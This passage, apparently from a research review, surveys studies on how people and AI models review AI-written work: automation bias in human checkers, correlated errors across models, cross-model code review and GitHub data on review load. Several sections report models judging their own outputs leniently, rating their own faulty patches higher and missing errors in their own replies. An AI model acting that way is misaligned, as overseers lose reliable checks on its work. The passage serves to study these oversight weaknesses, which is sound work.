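| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
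|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures. People shown the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The quotations came word for word from websites, so people could use them to reach a different conclusion from the model's. But the model chose them, so people could have missed a contrary source it hadn't found.

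These percentages combine missed errors with false alarms, because the AI sometimes called a true sentence inaccurate. They therefore measure how well people resisted bad advice in general, including advice to reject good work.

Showing people the AI's confidence alongside its verdict didn't protect them from its mistakes, and neither did warning them that the help could be misleading. In a separate test, people could earn a bonus equal to an hour's pay for accurate work, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

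The benefit of the quotations also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, people without help judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, and quotations made no significant difference. The full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A trial on new reviewers may therefore overstate how much an aid will help experienced ones.

The researchers also tried using people only on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure. They took a majority vote of people on those and accepted the AI's verdict on the other 1,638. This combined method was right on 89.3% of all the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Giving the people quotations raised its accuracy to 91.3%.

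This saved a lot of human work, but it missed the mistakes the AI was confident about. The AI made about 236 errors, and roughly 125 of them were in sentences that no person checked. These made up about three quarters of the errors that remained after the best version of the procedure. An organisation that sends people only the cases its model is unsure about also needs to check a sample of the others.

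### Offering several answers

If seeing a single verdict makes people stop thinking, showing them several possible answers might encourage them to compare. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about knowledge, long texts and deceptive behaviour. People saw the two most likely answers according to GPT-5-mini, each with an explanation.

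On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% with AI help, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct. Where they were wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions, so this kind of help would do little to stop the model's errors.

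*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found a worse result. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. People judged, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The items came from existing test sets, so the AI helpers generally weren't judging their own work. Some people saw three possible answers with short reasons from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Others worked through smaller questions for which Gemini had usually filled in an answer.

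The researchers took the majority answer from three people for each item. On items that Sonnet got wrong, these groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's help. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. Accuracy on the items the models got right rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A manager who compared only the overall scores, 62.5% without help and 61.7% with Sonnet's, would not have noticed that people were correcting far fewer of Sonnet's errors.

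In the study, people reviewing one set of detailed agent plans identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's. But with the suggestions, they raised fewer false alarms about safe plans. As with the mammogram readers, they may simply have become less willing to call any plan unsafe.

Showing people the right answer didn't help much either. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection test and 16% on a test of emotional understanding. They couldn't see which suggestion was Sonnet's top answer. Perhaps its reasons for the wrong answer were more convincing, or the same features of the case misled both people and the model.

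Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups of people could explain part of the fall. They also sorted items by the models' answers in a separate test, where the models could sometimes search the web, which the helpers couldn't do. The advice people saw may therefore have been wrong on some items that the study counted as ones the model got right. Even so, falls of 14 to 16 points with two different helpers are a serious concern.

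### Developers with an AI reviewer

Code review differs from these tasks because the reviewer has to find a problem that could be anywhere in the program. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting from an AI-written review. The researchers recorded more than 50 hours of the developers' work.

The developers considered most of the AI's findings valid. When they had its review, they concentrated on the lines it had flagged instead of looking for problems elsewhere. They reported more minor issues but didn't report a larger number of serious ones, and they didn't save time or become more confident in their reviews.

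With only 29 developers, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in finding serious bugs. But the shift in attention matters even if reviewers catch the same number of bugs overall. If the AI directs a reviewer to three minor problems at the top of a file, a serious error further down may get less attention than it would have without AI help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which benchmarks code review agents, cites the same pattern of results as a warning against relying too heavily on AI-written reviews.

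Reviewers may also behave differently just because they believe an AI wrote the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they looked for planted faults in short files, with some sections labelled as the work of an invented AI tool. The label made people take longer, but they didn't examine the code more closely. They had no AI review to read, so the result is about attitudes to AI-written code, not the effects of AI help.

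The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is closer to same-model review, since people could check the code with the agent that had written it. But every group had the agent, so we can't tell whether its help raised or lowered the number of defects they fixed.

### When the help is worth having

Help from the same model is most likely to raise the catch rate when it identifies a specific flaw that the person can confirm independently. For example, a reviewer can determine whether the "/safedir" bug is real with one test, without trusting the critic. Reviewers can check quotations from websites in a similar way. A model can also find mistakes during review that it made while writing, as people do when they reread their own work.

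The model's verdict gives the reviewer much less to check. When the verdict is right, people do better by following it, so overall accuracy can rise even as they correct fewer of the model's errors. That may be acceptable to a team that wants better decisions on average, but it should worry a team that employs reviewers to catch what the model misses, particularly if the model has already fixed every error it could find.

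AI help can make people more confident without making the final answers more accurate. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who worked through Gemini's smaller questions reported higher confidence than people without help. The researchers then tested a rule that used the person's answer whenever the person was more confident than the AI. The rule chose the helped people's answers more often, but the combined answers were no more accurate. The developers in the code review experiment didn't become more confident, so AI help doesn't always have this effect.

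Requiring approval doesn't make people doubtful either. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes with a GPT-4o pipeline that drafts literature reviews and stops three times for a person's approval. Asked afterwards how much they trusted its summaries without further checking, 35% answered four or five out of five. People who expected to save more time also tended to trust it more. The study measured only opinions, so some of those people might still have checked carefully for a real publication.

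### The missing experiment

None of these studies separates the effect of checking work with the same model that wrote it from the effect of having any AI help. Saunders and colleagues compared one model's critiques with no critiques. McAleese and colleagues used critics related to the model that wrote the work, and Jain and colleagues used only Gemini. Shi and colleagues used AI helpers from two companies, but each gave a different kind of help.

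The missing experiment would randomly assign reviewers to get help from the model that wrote the work, help from another model, or no help. It would use errors the writing model had itself made, including some that ordinary reviewers had overlooked. Finding those would require paying experts to examine the work for much longer than usual. The experiment would also include plenty of sound work to measure false alarms.

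If people catch more errors with help from a different model than from the one that wrote the work, the different model may just be more capable. To control for this, each of two models should write half of the work and help check both halves. If people catch fewer errors when the same model writes the work and helps check it, whichever model it is, shared blind spots are the likely cause. Researchers should also report separately how many errors people caught that the helper had missed.

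The experiment would have to be large. Distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 40% takes nearly 400 judgements of faulty work in each group, and more if each person makes several. The real difference could be smaller than 10 points, because another company's model may make similar errors. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than either model's did with people's.

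## Tests of models checking their own and each other's work

Tests without people can supply part of the missing experiment, because researchers can have many models check each other's work on thousands of items. A model may miss an error in its own work because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, in which case it would miss the same error in anyone's work. Or it may be able to recognise the error but judge its own work more leniently. Hiding the author or starting a fresh session can help only with leniency. If the model lacks the knowledge, the work needs a checker with different knowledge or a test that doesn't depend on knowledge.

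### Why raw agreement misleads

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If each is right only half the time, that figure falls to 50%. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence about whether a writer and a checker share blind spots.

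Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two 90% models matched on 91% of questions, they would score (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models' errors are independent, and 1 means the models are always right or wrong on the same questions. CAPA, the measure Goel and colleagues propose, instead treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as very similar.

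*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, which was how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. A model that would have made the same mistake is likely to approve it when checking another model's work. Among 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

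The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't mean that models share 60% of all their errors. The comparison with chance assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but question writers try to make some more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models look as if they had made the same error.

### Different models, similar errors

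In Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added another 8 percentage points on Hugging Face. Accuracy also mattered, and on HELM it mattered more than the developer. Accurate models tended to choose the same wrong answers even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

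Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. Both papers tested models from early 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

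Shared gaps in knowledge are enough to explain this. A judge without an answer key can only compare an answer with its own, so it passes the mistakes it would have made. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, particularly those from the same developer.

The same thing may happen with code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable. He notes that the models made broadly the same errors. Switching to another vendor changes the training procedure and usually the underlying model, he points out, but both vendors may have trained on much of the same public code.

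### What another checker adds

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models both accept a false claim. The researchers tested 15 open models on fixed statements that none of the models had written. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent. The 4-point difference came from the correlation between the models' errors, which averaged 0.25.

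The researchers compared model families using small classifiers, called probes, that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The probes' errors were less correlated across families than within them (0.26 against 0.36). Yet cross-family pairs jointly accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second kind of probe, cross-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a much larger spread than the differences between the two groups, so choosing an accurate checker would matter more than choosing one from another family. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it, so reviewers that reason at length may behave differently.

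With more than two checkers, a standard formula converts the average correlation *r* among *k* judges into the number of independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Because the judges had an average correlation of 0.39, the nine together were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

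All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority verdict was correct on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. Human annotators' errors were also correlated, but the same calculation gave them between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

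*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so another configuration from the same family added little.

| Study | What the models judged | Error correlation |
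|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | Product labels | 0.53 within a family, 0.34 across families |
| Kohli | How two sentences are related | 0.39 on average, mostly across families |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True and false claims, from the models' answers | 0.25 on average |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True and false claims, from internal activity | 0.36 within a family, 0.26 across families |

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and the correlations from *SynthAVE* apply to their misses. By the formula in the theory section, 5.8% of errors would get past both reviewers if they came from the same family, and 4.1% if they came from different families. If their misses were independent, only 1% would. Switching from the same family to different families therefore gives about a third of the reduction that independence would give.

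Even a very different kind of model can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, on grading essays, chatbot replies and other work against written criteria. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The developers' more expensive models made those errors too. A second classifier gave a similar result.

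In the last two tests of judges, by Kohli and by Rao and Callison-Burch, a judgment was wrong if it disagreed with people's. In about half of the mistakes shared by all nine of Kohli's judges, the judges saw a contradiction where most people didn't. On most of Rao and Callison-Burch's rating scales, Jev and the language models gave lower grades than the human raters. The models may therefore have shared a stricter reading of the instructions as well as real blind spots. There is less doubt about what counts as a mistake when a program fails a test.

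### Leniency towards a model's own output

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 177 programming problems and then predict which tests each solution would pass. The researchers measured how often each model predicted a pass on tests that a solution had failed. They then divided the rate for the model's own solutions by the rate for solutions from unrelated models.

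The ratio closely resembles Ghanem's ratio for shared blind spots. It was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to 1 for two of the three Gemma models. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its overall accuracy did not reveal the problem.

A ratio of 20 could arise without any favouritism. A capable model corrects the mistakes it recognises before it submits a program, so the failures that remain are mostly ones it can't recognise. Other models' programs still contain many mistakes that it can recognise. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for the difficulty of the task and the quality of the judge, but the ratio alone doesn't distinguish leniency from a failure to recognise mistakes. In either case, errors get through when a team's model reviews its own code.

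*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to separate self-preference from poor judgement. Researchers should compare how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from another model of about the same ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference. Without this comparison, a judge that guesses badly on hard questions can appear to favour itself.

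Another approach is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every model placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so the rest may have come from models favouring familiar content and phrasing.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of generated text, to remove the effect of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selection. But judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

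These results are consistent if a reviewing model is influenced both by how familiar an answer is and by a label saying who wrote it. Removing the author's name from a pull request is easy and may prevent the label's effect, but the code will still look like something the model would have written.

A conversation can show a model that the work it is reviewing is its own, just as a label can. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated whether code patches they had written were correct. When they weren't told whose patches they were, they rated a working patch higher than a faulty one in 99% of pairs. This fell to 89% when they rated a patch in the same turn in which they had written it. Faulty patches received most of the increase in ratings, and reasoning before answering didn't remove the bias.

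### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested leniency by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, a model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in the user's message, but when it appeared in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without objecting.

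Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, Tsui found an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning that for every 100 errors the models corrected in a user's message, they corrected only about 35 in their own replies. A lack of knowledge can't explain the other 65, because the models corrected those errors when they appeared to be someone else's. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

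Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show finished answers and almost never show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Training data for reasoning models contains many such corrections. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so they probably correct more planted errors of this kind.

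The planted errors were often mistakes that the models would never have made. Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the misses may have resulted from a weak attempt at checking, but this is strong evidence that for natural errors, a model's inability to recognise an error matters more than who appears to have made it.

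### A fresh session, a related model or another developer's model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran the broadest comparison, with 37 models and nine kinds of problem. They measured how much a checker would improve the final answers if the first model kept trying until the checker accepted one:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

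The gain from checking is the percentage of accepted answers that are right minus the percentage of all the model's answers that are right. If a model is right 70% of the time and 80% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 10 points. Models gained least from checking their own answers, a little more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in another family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

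Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate review by the same model repeats that work. Signs of self-checking appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family of reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of answers from two older families. The size of the advantage from using a checker from a different family is less certain, because a strong model checking other families is often checking weaker models, which make more errors for it to find.

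In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 contest problems, then review their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the draft unchanged or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
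|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own faulty drafts by rereading them. Claude fixed five more of those drafts than GPT-5.5 did, a difference that could be due to chance. On Claude's drafts, each model fixed three of the ten faulty programs, but GPT-5.5 also broke 13 correct ones. Review by a different model therefore helped when the stronger model checked the weaker one's drafts, but did harm the other way round. Claude did slightly better writing the program itself, with no review, than reviewing GPT-5.5's draft, at about half the cost.

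The harm came from letting the reviewer rewrite the program. A reviewer that could only comment would have raised 13 false alarms instead, and someone would have had to recognise them as false.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared fresh sessions with other developers' models as reviewers of longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. In the table, every reviewer outside the original session saw only the work itself.

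| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, original session | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, original session, second pass | 23% | 21% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |

On a score that combines both columns, only the second pass in the original session differed significantly from the fresh session. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had concluded that review improves when it is separated from production. That result still holds when a fresh session is compared with repeated review in one session. But after Song excluded a run whose records looked unreliable, the fresh session's advantage over a single review in the original session shrank to 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. A fresh session is therefore a sensible precaution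 against leniency, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to find more errors.

Pairs of reviews showed a clearer difference. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session found 85. But GPT-5.4 found 64 on its own, and the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. Much of the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model.

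The comparison may also understate what Claude found, because an automatic matcher compared each finding with a description in Korean, and many of the Claude reviews were in English. The fresh sessions varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs. Claude had planted the errors, so they weren't necessarily the kind it makes without noticing.

The best reviewer may depend on the type of work. The fresh Claude session scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code but much lower on tutorials. Song suggests that Claude benefits from knowing its own programming patterns, which would mean familiarity isn't always a weakness. With only ten pieces of each type and no significance test, these results are tentative but worth testing further.

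### When models find their own errors

Checking can be much easier than producing. Checking a finished Sudoku grid means looking at each row, column and box, while filling it in may take a long search. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on logic puzzles and mathematics, and least on questions of fact, where a checker needs the same knowledge as the writer. Code review involves both logic and facts. A reviewer can trace a loop to see that it stops one step early, but can't work out an older system's request limit that way.

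Models can also recognise their own mistakes when asked to look for them. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers used a theorem prover to confirm security flaws in AI-written code, then asked each model to review its own flawed code for vulnerabilities. The models identified 70 of the 89 samples (78.7%) as vulnerable. All 89 were vulnerable, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag safe code, and asking specifically about security surely helped. Even so, a review that found close to this share of a model's own vulnerabilities would be well worth running.

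*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after they were trained to do so, and also got better at checking other models' solutions.

Running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's opinion, but the reviewer has to choose a test that exposes the fault. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this with three current models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The models reviewed 90 patches that various AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework, and could write and run their own tests. All the patches had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard.

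| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Higher effort settings, which make a model think longer and use its tools more, clearly helped. Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at any setting. But every reviewer still accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones. If a sixth of incoming patches were wrong, as among Django patches that pass the standard tests, accepting only those that Opus approved at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

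These patches were unusually hard to judge, since easier faults would have failed the standard tests. The stricter standard may also have been too strict, so some of the acceptances may have been reasonable. An AI coder judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request didn't require the behaviour that the failing test checked. Excluding those 32 left too few patches to confirm that high effort was better than low.

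Django's code is public, and Opus could often reproduce the official fix from memory. When its reasoning appeared to rely on that memory, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. Harder patches may have prompted both the recall and the mistakes, but a reviewer that recognises a problem may also stop before checking whether the patch works.

Repeating a review may add little when the first attempt was thorough. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, and it gave the same verdict on all 20. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. Even so, a team that reruns the same reviewer and gets a second approval has learned much less than two approvals suggest.

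## Records and surveys of software teams reviewing AI-written code

Tests of models don't show how people review code under deadlines. Platforms such as GitHub record some of this work, including when someone opened a pull request, which account approved it, when it merged, and what reviewers wrote. Several groups of researchers have used these records to study whether people still review code when AI writes much of it, and their findings appear to conflict. At hundreds of companies, reviewers take longer and comment more. In prominent open-source AI projects, they write less than half as many comments per line as they did in early 2024. In one collection of agent-written pull requests, most of those that merged did so within six minutes.

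### Firms that adopt coding agents

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records from Jellyfish, which sells software that companies use to track engineering work. The records include activity on GitHub and in Jira, a program for managing tasks. Chen and Stratton could use staggered difference-in-differences because firms adopted coding agents at different times.

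Suppose one firm starts using agents in January and a similar firm waits until July. By spring, the time to approve a pull request has risen from 20 hours to 32 at the first firm and from 20 to 22 at the second. Whatever added two hours at the second firm probably affected the first as well, so the method attributes the other ten hours to agents. The published estimates average many comparisons like this one.

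The method assumes that the firms would have followed similar paths if neither had adopted agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because when a firm adopts agents depends heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just before a big project, because the project would have lengthened the review queue anyway.

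Chen and Stratton revised the paper as new data came in. The figures for the November revision come from a newsletter article, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

| | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Records run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks in Jira | Small increase that could be due to chance | +13.7%, borderline significant |
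| Review | Slower, with more comments and more changes sent back | Time to approval +56.1%, comments per change +38.6% |

The two versions cover different firms and periods, so their figures can't be combined. They also differ somewhat on how much finished work agents add. The August estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%, and the November estimate is higher than that. Both versions conclude that review is the bottleneck.

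This is good evidence that most of these firms did not start rubber-stamping code. If reviewers had begun approving whatever arrived, approvals would have become faster and comments rarer. Earlier the same week, Woodruff had claimed that most teams respond to the surge in code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the revision.

Whether reviewers read more carefully is less certain. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once begun, but a review that lasts two days may include only an hour of reading. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton estimate a 43.4% rise in review labour. The amount of code rose 44%, so the effort per line seems to have stayed about the same.

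More comments could also mean the code got worse. Reviewers may be finding more errors but a smaller share of those present, as in the time model in the theory section. One of the 21 engineers the economists interviewed said his company had outages caused by AI-generated code and now requires a senior engineer to approve all such code. A rule like that lengthens the wait for approval even if nobody reads more closely.

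The November version also found no significant change in bug reports per developer. If review had collapsed while the number of changes rose by a third, at least some failures should have been visible. But bug reports include only the problems that someone notices and writes down. A policyholder's name copied into a log, as in the insurer's pull request, might never be reported. Some errors take months to surface, and a developer with an agent may fix a bug on the spot without reporting it. As Woodruff points out, the study has no data on outages, and firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

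Other proxies for quality have similar problems. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts, in which a team undoes a merged change, as a main measure, because teams also revert changes when they redesign something.

The companies in Jellyfish's data mostly use agents with a person closely involved. Agents working on their own opened about 1% of pull requests at the median company and about 10% at companies in the top tenth (Platform Engineering, 2026). The person who opens a pull request has therefore usually seen some of the work before a colleague reviews it.

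Hiring more reviewers would not quickly remove the bottleneck. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, and new reviewers would need time to learn it. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises 57.8% if review continues at its current pace and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers will respond to this prospect by making review look faster, for example by setting targets for time to merge.

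### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) that individual developers who adopt AI tools write far more code but release only slightly more software. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common.

Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would have without them. They made 2.5 times as many pull requests but only 1.3 times as many releases. The increase in code is much larger than the one Chen and Stratton found, partly because their firm-level averages include engineers who rarely use the new tools.

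Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how well a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, just as a second bus is useless without a second driver, while at infinity they are interchangeable. The estimate is 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions. If human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, teams would change the ratio in which they use the two by only about 2.5%.

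With this elasticity, and assuming for simplicity that code and effort have equal weight, the output of one stage is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where each quantity starts at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further. Doubling both doubles the output. The actual weights differ from stage to stage, and agents help with some later stages too, but the ceiling arises in the same way.

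The estimate doesn't show that review is the human task that delays releases. Between a pull request and a release, people also test the software, decide what to include and choose when to publish. A team might also put more changes into each release, which would make its output appear to grow less than it does. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), questions whether software moves along a neat production line, since a single commit often alters fifty files. It still says that human gatekeeping and coordination offset much of the gain.

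Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from how much people used new apps. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total use in the first three months did not rise. The extra code could be poor, or users might not have found the new apps yet. Either way, a limit on output shows that code still passes through people before it reaches users, but not how carefully they check it.

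### Comments per change and comments per line

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether developers understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. It studied 2,135 public code repositories from organisations that develop AI, comparing January to March 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

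Comments per line can fall while comments per change rise. Suppose a typical change grows from 100 lines with two comments to 300 lines with three comments. Comments per change have risen by 50%, but comments per thousand lines have halved, from 20 to 10. A study of these changes could report that review had become closer or less close, depending on which measure it used.

This only partly explains the disagreement with Chen and Stratton. Bodkin and colleagues published figures detailed enough to calculate both measures for the changes that people reviewed.

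| | Lines per change | Comments per change | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, traces of AI use | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| June 2026, no traces | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |

Comments per change fell too, by about a quarter. Comments per line fell mostly because changes got bigger, particularly when developers used AI. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, by contrast, lines of code grew only slightly more than pull requests, so the average change became about 6% longer. Comments per change rose 39%, so comments per line must also have risen.

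Several differences could explain why the two studies found different trends. Chen and Stratton subtract whatever also happened at firms that had not yet adopted agents. If reviewers everywhere have been commenting less since 2024, their method would remove that decline, while a simple comparison with 2024 would include it. Companies can also tell employees to review each other's work, while a project that relies partly on volunteers cannot. Finally, 79.1% of Chen and Stratton's firms had adopted AI review tools. People still wrote most of the comments, but if the count includes the tools' comments, some of the increase did not come from human reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues counted only comments by people.

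A thousand lines may also need fewer comments than before, because AI reviewers can catch minor problems before a person looks and the line counts include automatically generated files that nobody would read closely. The fall among changes without traces of AI may still be due to AI, because many tools leave no trace. Bodkin and colleagues detected AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period and describe this as a minimum.

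### Accounts that submit in bulk

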